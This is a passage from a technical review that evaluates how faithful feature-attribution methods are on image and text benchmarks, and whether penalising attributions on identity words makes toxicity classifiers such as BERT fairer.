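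Some of these false alarms may be partly correct. A tag that raised the probability of a class from 0.2 to 0.4 might not change any classification, so the model would count as normal, but a faithful score should still reflect the effect. SSIM also measures how similar two maps look, not what share of the total score falls on the tag, which would matter more for a penalty.

The results for blur are worse. When models relied on a blurred background, the similarity between their maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. This standard is perhaps too strict, because the ideal map covers the whole background and a network could recognise blur from a small patch of it. But in another comparison, which doesn't have this problem, the map from a model that relied on the blur looked more like the map from a normal model than like the ideal map, for every method and dataset.

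Adebayo and colleagues focused mainly on people who don't know what signal to look for. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. For models that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about such signals. Only one group clearly rejected these models, with a median rating of 2. That group had received the warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

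The human part of the study matters less for fairness penalties, since a developer who writes a penalty has already named the feature and software reads the score. The false alarms matter more, and so does a condition that Adebayo and colleagues attach to their positive results, that the attribution must explain the class associated with the signal. A résumé classifier with twenty occupations might use gender mainly to decide on one of them, and a penalty on the scores for the other nineteen could miss that use.

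All of these experiments used images. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study by Bastings and colleagues, who found that a method's performance depends on the task, the planted signal and the dataset.

### Can a classifier read what people cannot?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity figures are very hard to interpret. To show this, they made two kinds of artificial map for a simple task, telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. The ideal maps put all the emphasis on the stripe when a model relied on it, and the random maps were pure noise. On the measure for finding a known signal, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the random maps 0.965.

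That is a serious problem for the measure, though perhaps not always such a large one. In the randomisation tests, Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the result probably depends a lot on how researchers scale the maps and how much of each map is blank. A figure like 0.65 means little without a comparison, so the gaps between the columns in the table above are safer evidence than the figures themselves.

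Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human reader with a classifier. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, and computed attributions for all of them. Using the attributions from 70 models of each kind, they trained the classifier to predict whether a model relied on the signal. Its accuracy on the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing gives 0.5, and artificial attribution maps of pure noise gave 0.51.

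Researchers tested Integrated Gradients on two sets of computer-generated shapes, the flat dSprites and the three-dimensional 3dshapes. The signal was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
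| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The unrelated images did not contain the signal and came from classes that had nothing to do with it. The second network still identified nearly every 3dshapes model that relied on a signal, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person. They conclude that attributions contain a lot of information about a model's dependence on unwanted signals, often in a form that people can't perceive.

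This is good evidence against the claim that the maps are uninformative, but weaker support for penalties. The second network learned from 140 labelled models, all trained with the same kind of signal, and a developer with one biased classifier has no such collection. As with the randomisation tests, a method that moved every score to a neighbouring feature could also still do well, and a penalty on the pixels of the square would then act on the wrong pixels.

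### Sentences that differ only in gender

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark closest to the fairness penalties, and it uses text with gendered words. It takes 1,610 sentences about people from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and writes each one in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt" in the male version. *GECOBench* then trains models to classify sentences by version.

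The dataset has two forms. One changes only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, as in this example. The other changes every gendered word, so the aunt also becomes an uncle. In both, the correct answer is the set of words that Wilming and colleagues changed, because only those words differ systematically between the versions.

The measure of success is **mass accuracy**, the share of a sentence's total score that falls on the changed words, after all the scores are rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. A method that gives 0.9 to "She" and nothing to "her" still gets 0.9, which is sensible because a model may need only one of the two words. In the example sentence, two of the seven words change, so random scores would average 2/7, or about 0.29, and they would average less in a longer sentence with the same number of changed words.

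Wilming and colleagues adapted BERT in several ways to vary what the model had learned. BERT's attention layers combine the words' embeddings, and an output layer makes the classification. The researchers also trained a small network with one attention layer from scratch, so that it would contain no gender stereotypes from earlier training.

| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, subject words changed |
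|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | Original | Original | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| New output layer only | Original | Original | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| New embeddings | Trained from scratch | Original | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Adjusted embeddings | Fine-tuned | Original | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Adjusted embeddings and attention | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network | Trained from scratch | Trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

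The comparison covers eight methods: the gradient, gradient times input, DeepLift, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients. Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT and always beat random scores. LIME and Gradient SHAP were the next best. When only the subject words changed, most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25, so more than three-quarters of the score fell on words that were the same in all three versions. Mass accuracy was often above 0.25 when all the gendered words changed, partly because more words counted as correct.

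In Wilming and colleagues' results, the quality of the attributions depended on which layers were trained, and not just on the number of fine-tuned layers, as they describe it. With all gendered words changed, the two models with new or adjusted embeddings and original attention layers gave the best attributions. Fine-tuning the attention layers as well made the attributions worse, although accuracy hardly changed. In one sentence, gradient times input gave "she" a high score for the model with new embeddings, but for the model with fine-tuned attention it scored the name "Bella" higher.

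Wilming and colleagues think that BERT's embeddings contain gender stereotypes and that these shift the scores towards other words. A model might treat "kitchen" as a sign of a female subject and still classify the sentence correctly because "he" outweighs it. The results from the small network support this explanation, since nearly all the methods did much better on it, and gradient times input did best. But that network is also far simpler than BERT, and attribution methods may work better on simple models.

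If the stereotype explanation is right, a score on "kitchen" correctly shows that the model uses the word. The benchmark counts the score as an error because it tests whether a word is statistically associated with the label, not whether the model uses it. One of the comparison methods shows how much these standards can differ. It scores each word by its covariance with the label, without using the model, yet no attribution method beat it on any version of BERT. It would be worthless as a measure of faithfulness because it gives the same scores for a trained model and a random one.

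The standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose that an exam mark is ability plus a bonus that depends only on someone's group, and that ability itself is unrelated to group. A model can recover ability exactly by subtracting the bonus:

$$\text{ability} = \text{mark} - \text{bonus(group)}$$

Group has no association with ability, so by the benchmark's standard it should get a score of zero. But the model uses group in every prediction, so changing someone's group would change the output. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming and colleagues cite suppressors as one reason attribution methods do badly on their standard, but for a fairness penalty those methods would be right to give group a nonzero score.

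The three versions differ only in the changed words, so a model that is right 99% of the time must be using them. If a method gives them less attribution than chance would, it has probably missed words that the model uses. To find out whether the scores on other words are also errors, someone would have to replace a word such as "kitchen" and rerun the model.

### Remove and retrain

Planted signals are artificial, and a method might handle a hospital tag better or worse than the features that models normally learn. Removal tests use ordinary models instead. If a method has found the important features, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

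The difficulty is that the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed because it wasn't trained on images like them.

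Hooker and colleagues based their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on this result. For a given method, they score every pixel in every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring fraction with the average colour, and train a ResNet-50 network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat the training five times and average the accuracy. They rate a method more highly if it causes a larger drop in accuracy.

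A test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a ranking that was exactly upside down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone, as it should.

On ImageNet, the accuracy after retraining was as follows.

| Pixels removed | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
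|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edges, found without any model | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Highest gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Highest Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Highest Guided Backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| Highest VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

The three standard methods mostly did worse than random removal, though Guided Backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. The methods in the last two rows of the table also use gradients, but compute them for 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Without the pixels that these two methods picked, the network could barely learn. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did no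 better than random removal. Results were similar on photographs of birds and food.

The signs of the scores explain a small part of this result. The standard ranking removes pixels with large positive scores first and pixels with large negative scores last, even though both affect the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, all three standard methods did slightly better than random. Squaring makes the comparison fairer for most attribution penalties, which also square the scores or take their absolute values.

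Integrated Gradients also did poorly in later tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing pixels selected by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for neural networks) did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports the same contrast between Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, and notes that satisfying axioms such as completeness evidently doesn't guarantee good performance.

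### What does retraining measure?

These results are less damaging than they look, because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. If a network uses scattered pixels and a method correctly identifies them, removing them may not lower the network's accuracy, because the retrained network can use the pixels next to them. A method that marks whole objects leaves no such neighbours. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the standard methods removed more widely spread pixels. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 study, just smoothing one method's maps raised its performance to about the level of GradCAM. A method's ROAR result therefore seems to depend on how smooth its maps are, as well as on how well they identify the pixels the network uses.

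Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that was scored, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone. They suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more of the input is removed. In a table with good proxies there may be no such drop, because the proxies remain in the data.

The earlier linear model shows how this could mislead a fairness audit. When the protected attribute and the other feature had a correlation of 0.99, a model without the attribute was almost as accurate as one that relied on it heavily. A removal test would therefore suggest that the attribute's high score was a mistake. But the original model does use the attribute, because changing it for one person changes that person's prediction. ROAR tests whether a feature has information that a new model could not get from the other features, while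 a penalty on direct use has to be based on what the present model does.

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the gap. If a method always blanks out a bird-shaped region, the network may be able to identify the bird from the outline alone, and a method that found exactly the right pixels would then score poorly. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reviews several studies that criticise filling every gap with the same fixed value, and a successor, ROAD ("remove and debias"), that tries to avoid the problem.

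### Different replacements, different winners

Many researchers skip retraining because it takes a lot of computation. They usually use a test called deletion instead, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels step by step and records how fast the original model's output falls. Another test, insertion, starts from an image made only of replacement values and puts the highest-scoring pixels back. For both tests, researchers must choose the replacement values.

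In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 network with more than 15 attribution methods, using 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between replacements that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a replacement that suited it. A vision transformer gave similarly unstable rankings.

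They trace the instability to how the test changes the inputs, which matters even for linear models. The model in the earlier example predicts someone's capital as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. For the person in that example, setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction by far more than setting the second to zero. A test that sets investments to zero therefore favours methods that rank the first investment higher, such as gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. If the test instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 dollar to an investment, the prediction moves by about 0.53 on average for the first investment and by 5 for the second, so the plain gradient scores best.

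Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models in general, although their result for noise needs a small correction. They define a good method as one that makes the output fall quickly, but noise that is always positive makes the output rise when the weights are positive. In that case, the gradient ranks best only if the test measures the size of the change. Their main point still holds, because the change in output depends only on the weights when the test uses noise, but also on the input values when it uses zeros.

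Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion on ResNet-50, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike anything in the training data. Methods therefore scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

No existing replacement solved the problem. Those that removed more information also made the images stranger, and the network confidently assigned some supposedly blank images to a class. A generative model can fill gaps realistically, but it may put back what the test was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will probably replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search, for each network, for a blank image that produces no activity just before the output layer. This offered a better compromise,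 but the blank image is different for every network.

The choice of replacement also affects evidence from text. Wang and colleagues masked words without retraining BERT and ranked DecompX, occlusion and Integrated Gradients highest, but a different replacement might have changed the order. Still, protected features have a natural replacement that pixels lack, the word or value for another group. For example, changing "I am gay" to "I am straight" still gives a normal sentence.

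Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The tests described here disagree as well:

| Method | Planted tag | Gendered words | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Finds the tag, with strong false alarms | Not among the best | Usually worse than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Finds the tag, with strong false alarms | Best on every BERT model | Usually worse than random |
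| Guided Backpropagation | Best at finding the tag, with the strongest false alarms | Not among the best | Usually worse than random |

Much of the disagreement is expected because the tests use different standards. The planted-tag test comes closest to testing what a penalty requires, since it compares the score with a dependence that the researchers had confirmed by changing the input.

### Features inside a language model

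Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and BERT. A more recent test concerns the internal features of a language model, to which a fairness penalty might also be applied. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

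The researchers first trained two probes, small classifiers that read these features and predict whether a film review is positive. The linear probe was right about 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, about 74%. They then used SHAP and other methods to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction. Finally, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

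The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and these measured effects. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
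| Gradient times input, neural network probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |

SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of a feature's effect and gave no reliable indication of its direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random samples of 20 features, no result remained significant after the correction. The attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods would have been a misleading check on their accuracy.

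The weak correlations may not be due to SHAP itself, because the scores explain the probe, while the measured effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, so its low correlation must have another cause, most likely differences between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people usually want such scores to explain the language model. Fel and colleagues propose a penalty on internal directions that avoids this mismatch, since it uses attributions for the model's own output instead of a probe's.

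The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 reviews, but a penalty uses a score for each example. For single sentences, counting only active features, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural network. Its correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 and 0.09, respectively.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits that should change a sentence's sentiment. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to stand out. The first result is more relevant to a penalty on identity words, which applies only when the word is present. All of these results come from one small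 model, one layer and one task, so they justify caution but not a much stronger conclusion.

### Misses and false alarms in a penalty

A **miss** is a low score on a feature that the model uses, and a **false alarm** is a high score on a feature that it doesn't. To see what each does in training, let $r$ be the model's real reliance on an identity word and let $b$ be the error in the score. The penalty is then

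$$\lambda (r + b)^2$$

In a complete miss, the error cancels the reliance. If $r = 0.3$ and $b = -0.3$, the score and the correction are both zero, so training leaves the model unchanged. The developer concludes from the zero score that there was nothing to fix.

A false alarm can do more harm. Suppose the model doesn't use the word, so $r = 0$, but an error that training cannot change makes the score 0.1. The penalty is smallest when $r = -0.1$, so training pushes the model to start using the word in the opposite direction. In a toxicity classifier, "gay" would make comments look *less* toxic. The ordinary loss counteracts this, but at the penalty strength that Liu and Avci chose, a score of 0.1 adds 10,000 to the loss, so the ordinary loss would have little effect.

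If training can change the error in the score, it may remove the false alarm without making the model rely on anything new. Accuracy can still suffer, as with the overstated score in the earlier example of words A and B.

Errors that vary at random are less dangerous. If $b$ is 0.1 in half of the comments and −0.1 in the other half, and $r$ is the same in all of them, the average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(r + 0.1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(r - 0.1)^2 = \lambda(r^2 + 0.01)$$

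This is smallest at $r = 0$, which is what the developer wants. A flexible network could still learn a different $r$ for each kind of comment and fit the errors one by one, but only if the errors follow a pattern it can detect.

Identity words are more like the hospital tag than the blurred background, because the developer knows where they are and they take up a small part of the input. If the image results carry over to text, a penalty on these words is therefore more likely to suffer from false alarms than from outright misses. Misses are the greater risk for signals spread across a whole text, such as dialect or writing style, which a penalty on a list of words does not cover. With either error, training can bring the word's score to zero, so a developer has to swap the word and rerun the model to find out whether the model uses it.

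## Does penalising attributions to identity words make text classifiers fairer?

Liu and Avci judged their penalty mainly by swapping words. They used fill-in-the-blank sentences that Dixon and colleagues had written for an earlier study. "Being ___ is wonderful" is harmless whichever group fills the blank, and "You are a moronic ___" is always toxic. Since nothing varies except the identity word, a fair classifier should make the same mistakes for every word on the list. The false positive disparity adds up the departures from this ideal:

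$$\sum_{w} \big|\,\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_w\,\big|$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate over all sentences, and FPR$_w$ is the rate for sentences containing the identity word $w$. The false negative disparity is the same sum computed with the false negative rate, the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Both sums grow with the length of the word list, so they aren't percentages and can't be compared with the gaps in other studies.

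| Training | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 2.77 | 3.51 | 0.885 |
| Ten times the weight on comments with identity words | 2.90 | 3.06 | 0.850 |
| One placeholder for every identity word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.930 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.952 |
| Attribution penalty, added to a finished classifier | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.925 |

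These figures are averages of five runs. The largest variance in any cell was 0.013 (a standard deviation of about 0.11), so chance differences between runs cannot explain the fall from 2.77 to 0.01.

The placeholder's disparities are zero by construction, because replacing every identity word with it turns "Being gay is wonderful" and "Being straight is wonderful" into the same sentence, which any classifier must treat alike. A classifier that called everything harmless would also have no disparity, so the AUC matters too, and it was highest with the penalty.

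The second row of the table is a control that gives comments with identity words more influence on training but doesn't limit how the model uses those words. In this control, the average attribution on "gay" rose from 0.272 to 0.353, and the false positive disparity did not fall. So the penalty's success isn't just a result of giving those comments more influence.

### The same classifiers on real comments

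Liu and Avci also tested the classifiers on about 32,000 Wikipedia comments, and separately on those that contain identity words. The last two columns give mistakes as a share of all comments with identity words.

| Training | Accuracy, all comments | F1, all comments | F1, identity words | Harmless but flagged | Toxic but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 95.5% | 0.728 | 0.692 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
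| Ten times the weight | 95.7% | 0.739 | 0.704 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| One placeholder | 93.9% | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Attribution penalty | 95.8% | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Penalty on a finished classifier | 95.5% | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

F1 is more informative than accuracy here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would still be about 90% accurate. F1 fell from 0.728 to 0.607 with the placeholder, which Liu and Avci attribute to the loss of useful information, and rose to 0.752 with the penalty. They conclude that the penalty does not reduce performance on the original task. That seems reasonable, but the improvement is less certain, since the variance between runs reached 0.012 for at least one figure on the full test set.

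On comments with identity words, the penalty changed the decisions much less than the template results might suggest. It cut false alarms from 11 to 8 in every thousand comments and left missed toxic comments at 57 or 58. False alarms, the errors that motivated the method, were about a fifth as common as missed toxic comments before the penalty. The ranking of these comments improved more clearly, with AUC rising from 0.910 to 0.949. None of these figures compares groups, so they can't show whether the remaining mistakes affect, say, Muslims and Christians equally.

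Liu and Avci preferred the templates because their real test comments share the bias of the training data. The templates are a good test of whether the penalty reduced the model's reliance on identity words or only lowered their attributions. If it had only lowered the attributions, switching the words would still have changed the classifications. Switching them almost never changed the classifications unevenly, which suggests that Integrated Gradients was faithful enough for this classifier and these sentences.

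But the sentences are short and easy. The toxic ones contain words like "hate", "moronic" and "disgusting", so a classifier can recognise them without knowing what an identity word means in context. The sentences also name groups only by words on a list. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* describes a model that was trained to avoid bias against the word "Muslim" but still labelled a statement as hate speech, because it attended to "quran" instead. Templates without such proxies can't detect this. Liu and Avci add that a set of templates may reflect the biases of whoever wrote it.

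### Penalties on BERT and RoBERTa

Wang and colleagues instead measured group differences on real comments from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They used comments that mention race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish), and left out those with slurs, since a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity. Their study covers five language models, but they applied the penalty to only two, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, both small by current standards. The other three, versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 to 8 billion parameters, classified comments by following a prompt.

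For each type of bias, they trained separate models with penalties on attention, gradients, gradient times input and occlusion, and averaged the results over three runs. They also tried attention flow, which follows attention weights through the layers. They mainly measured the gaps between groups in accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, and the average individual unfairness.

The gap in false negative rates fell substantially for race, gender and religion, and Wang and colleagues report that this held for both models and both datasets. Other improvements depended on the type of bias. The accuracy gap also shrank considerably for gender, individual unfairness fell for race, and all three group gaps fell for religion. Most penalties reduced accuracy little or not at all, and penalising the L1 norm of the gradient raised it slightly for gender.

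Most of these results appear as charts, but Wang and colleagues give exact figures for their only trial of Integrated Gradients, which looked at race in BERT. The table shows these figures in percentage points, converted so that lower values mean greater fairness.

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Penalty on L1 norm | Penalty on L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
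| Gap in false negative rate | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

Overall accuracy was 79.0% for ordinary BERT and between 77.7% and 78.6% with a penalty. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each measure, so the figures in a column may come from different models. Each penalty column also contains a repeated value, either 3.34 or 3.42, and the accuracies beside the repeats are identical in the original. This could be a copying error. If so, the L1 column is the safer source for the false negative gap.

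Even so, the penalty didn't make the model fairer on every measure. The gap in false negative rates fell by three-quarters, but the gap in false positive rates tripled. Individual unfairness, the measure most closely tied to direct use of the identity word, fell by only about a fifth.

The false negative gap may have been so much larger to begin with because a larger share of toxic comments than of harmless ones score near the decision threshold. Suppose that a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred 2 units below the threshold for harmless comments and exactly on it for toxic ones. If naming one group adds 0.3 to the score, that group's false negative rate drops from 50% to 38%, but its false positive rate rises only from 2.3% to 4.5%. The same reliance on a word therefore creates a gap of 12 points among toxic comments and 2 points among harmless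 ones.

Removing the 0.3 would close both gaps in this invented case. In BERT, the false positive gap widened, so something else must have affected it. Real comments about black and white people differ in more than the identity word, and the model's response to that word may have partly offset those other differences. If so, the original gap of 1.04 was small because two larger effects partly cancelled. Wang and colleagues don't investigate this, and chance could also account for part of the change.

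### How do the older methods compare?

Wang and colleagues tested six established methods on the same data, including balancing the number of comments about each group and discouraging the model from concentrating its attention on a few words. None improved every measure, and some worked on only one of the two datasets. Causal debiasing, for example, lowered individual unfairness about gender in every BERT and RoBERTa model trained on Civil Comments, but in none trained on Jigsaw.

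The exception was **counterfactual data augmentation**, which adds copies of the training comments with the group swapped. It lowered individual unfairness for every type of bias, on both datasets, in both BERT and RoBERTa. But it could make group gaps much worse. These are the results for race in BERT on Civil Comments, from a different set of runs than the previous table:

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Counterfactual data augmentation |
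|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Gap in accuracy | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.50 | 5.88 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 10.04 | 18.45 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.17 | 0.50 |

Here the model nearly stopped responding to which race a comment named, yet the false negative gap, the difference in missed toxic comments, almost doubled. An attribution penalty that removed all direct use of identity words might have the same effect, so we can't assume that the fall in this gap under the penalty follows naturally from ignoring those words.

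In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues combined data augmentation with a penalty on gradient times input. The figures below are average individual unfairness. The figures for each method alone are calculated from the changes they report.

| Training | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation alone | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Penalty on L1 norm alone | 1.47 | 0.55 |
| Penalty on L2 norm alone | 2.76 | 0.64 |
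| Data augmentation and L1 penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Data augmentation and L2 penalty | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Data augmentation, which needs no attributions, beat the penalty on this measure. This is unsurprising, because augmentation trains the model on pairs much like those that individual unfairness compares. The combinations did better than either method alone. However, the comparison does not include accuracy, and a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have an individual unfairness of zero. The values of 0.001 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well those models detected toxic comments.

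Wang and colleagues nevertheless find that penalties almost always match or beat the older methods on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness. They used the same measure to choose the penalty strength, so its details matter.

### Was it the tuning?

By Wang and colleagues' account, earlier work found that such a penalty could lower a sensitive feature's score and still leave a model unfair. They credit their better results to tuning the penalty strength $\alpha$ for fairness as well as accuracy, by maximising

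$$H = \frac{2AF}{A + F}$$

on held-out comments, where $A$ is accuracy as a percentage and $F$ is 100 minus the measure of unfairness. This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.

The explanation is plausible, because selecting on $H$ can favour a strong penalty that lowers accuracy by half a point, while selecting on accuracy alone would rule it out however much fairer it made the model. At an accuracy of 79 and a fairness of 96, one point of accuracy changes $H$ about as much as 1.5 points of fairness.

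Wang and colleagues don't report testing this, though. They had already trained models across the grid of values for $\alpha$, so with little extra work they could have selected again by accuracy alone and compared the results.

There is also reason to doubt that tuning is the full explanation. Liu and Avci tuned for F1 alone and still removed nearly all the disparity on their templates. In their data, a very strong penalty happened to give the best F1. Tuning for the task therefore doesn't always select too weak a penalty, although their classifier and fairness measures were different.

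A more serious problem is that group gaps on a few hundred held-out comments predicted group gaps on the test comments no better than chance when Wang and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased models, as they report in a footnote. If the same was true across values of $\alpha$, then tuning for a small false negative gap meant choosing a value almost at random, and tuning can't explain why that gap fell. Held-out comments predicted individual unfairness on the test set much better, so the tuning explanation is more convincing for that measure.

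The false negative gap may have fallen so consistently simply because it was larger to begin with. In ordinary BERT on Civil Comments, it was 10 points for race, 12 for gender and 31 for religion, while the false positive gap was 0.5, 0.03 and 5.8. A method can hardly improve on a gap of 0.03, and almost any change to the model is likely to widen it. For race, in the runs with Integrated Gradients, the scoring rule would also have justified losing 5.6 points of accuracy to eliminate the false negative gap, but less than 0.7 to eliminate the false positive gap.

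Choosing among several values of $\alpha$ also gives the penalised models more chances to score well than the ordinary model had. A fairer comparison would train several ordinary models from different random starts and select one by the same rule. Even without a penalty, BERT's false negative gap for race differed by more than a point between the two sets of runs above.

Small test sets make some of these results noisy. The Jigsaw test set for religion had 200 comments for each group. If a tenth of them were toxic, as in Liu and Avci's data, each group would have 20 toxic comments, and changing the decision on one of them would move the group's false negative rate by 5 percentage points. The Civil Comments results deserve more weight because they are based on 2,000 comments for each racial group.

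### Why might a rough score still help?

The scores that worked best in training were not the ones that looked most faithful. Attention did far worse than occlusion in Wang and colleagues' masking test, yet penalties on attention were among the most effective on BERT. The L2 norm of gradient times input did about as badly as attention in that test, but penalising it gave a good balance of fairness and accuracy across models and datasets. These results suggest that a penalty can work without an accurate account of each prediction.

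One hypothesis is that the penalty acts as a general constraint on the model's sensitivity to identity words. Let $e$ be the embedding of the word in a comment and $e'$ the embedding of the word for another group. If $f$ is smooth, swapping them changes the output by

$$f(e') - f(e) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(e + t(e' - e)\big) \cdot (e' - e)\, dt$$

and the size of this change is at most the distance between the two embeddings times the steepest slope on the line between them. A penalty on the norm of the gradient flattens the slope in every direction at once. It doesn't have to rank the words in a comment correctly, or know whether "gay" pushed a particular prediction up or down. It only has to keep the slope small, and errors that would make the score a bad explanation may do little harm.

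The slope has to stay small between the two words as well as at each of them, and the earlier example of a steep step shows how that can fail. But training applies the penalty to thousands of comments with different identity words and contexts, which should leave fewer places where a steep step could remain. A penalty on attention could work more crudely. If it drives the attention on a word close to zero, less information about that word reaches the position BERT predicts from, whether or not attention was a good explanation beforehand.

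Wang and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with a penalty on only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her"), but still measured fairness with their full list of 222 words for each gender. Fairness improved almost as much as when they penalised the full list, and accuracy was higher. This would happen if the constraint spread from pronouns to related words, but it could also happen because pronouns are so common that penalising them already covers most of the comments.

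Neither study tested the hypothesis, and there is another possible explanation. Penalising the attributions of *any* words, not only identity words, might make a model smoother and less confident. Individual unfairness measures a change in probability, so this alone could reduce it.

Penalising randomly chosen words would test whether the gain in fairness comes from constraining identity words or from regularisation in general. The random words should match the identity words in number and frequency, and both versions of the experiment should use the same values of $\alpha$ and the same selection rule. If penalising random words reduced unfairness as much as penalising identity words, the gain would come from regularisation in general. Running both versions with attention and with occlusion would also show how much the quality of the score matters, since the two methods differ widely in the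 masking test.

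## Does making attributions alike across groups make predictions fairer?

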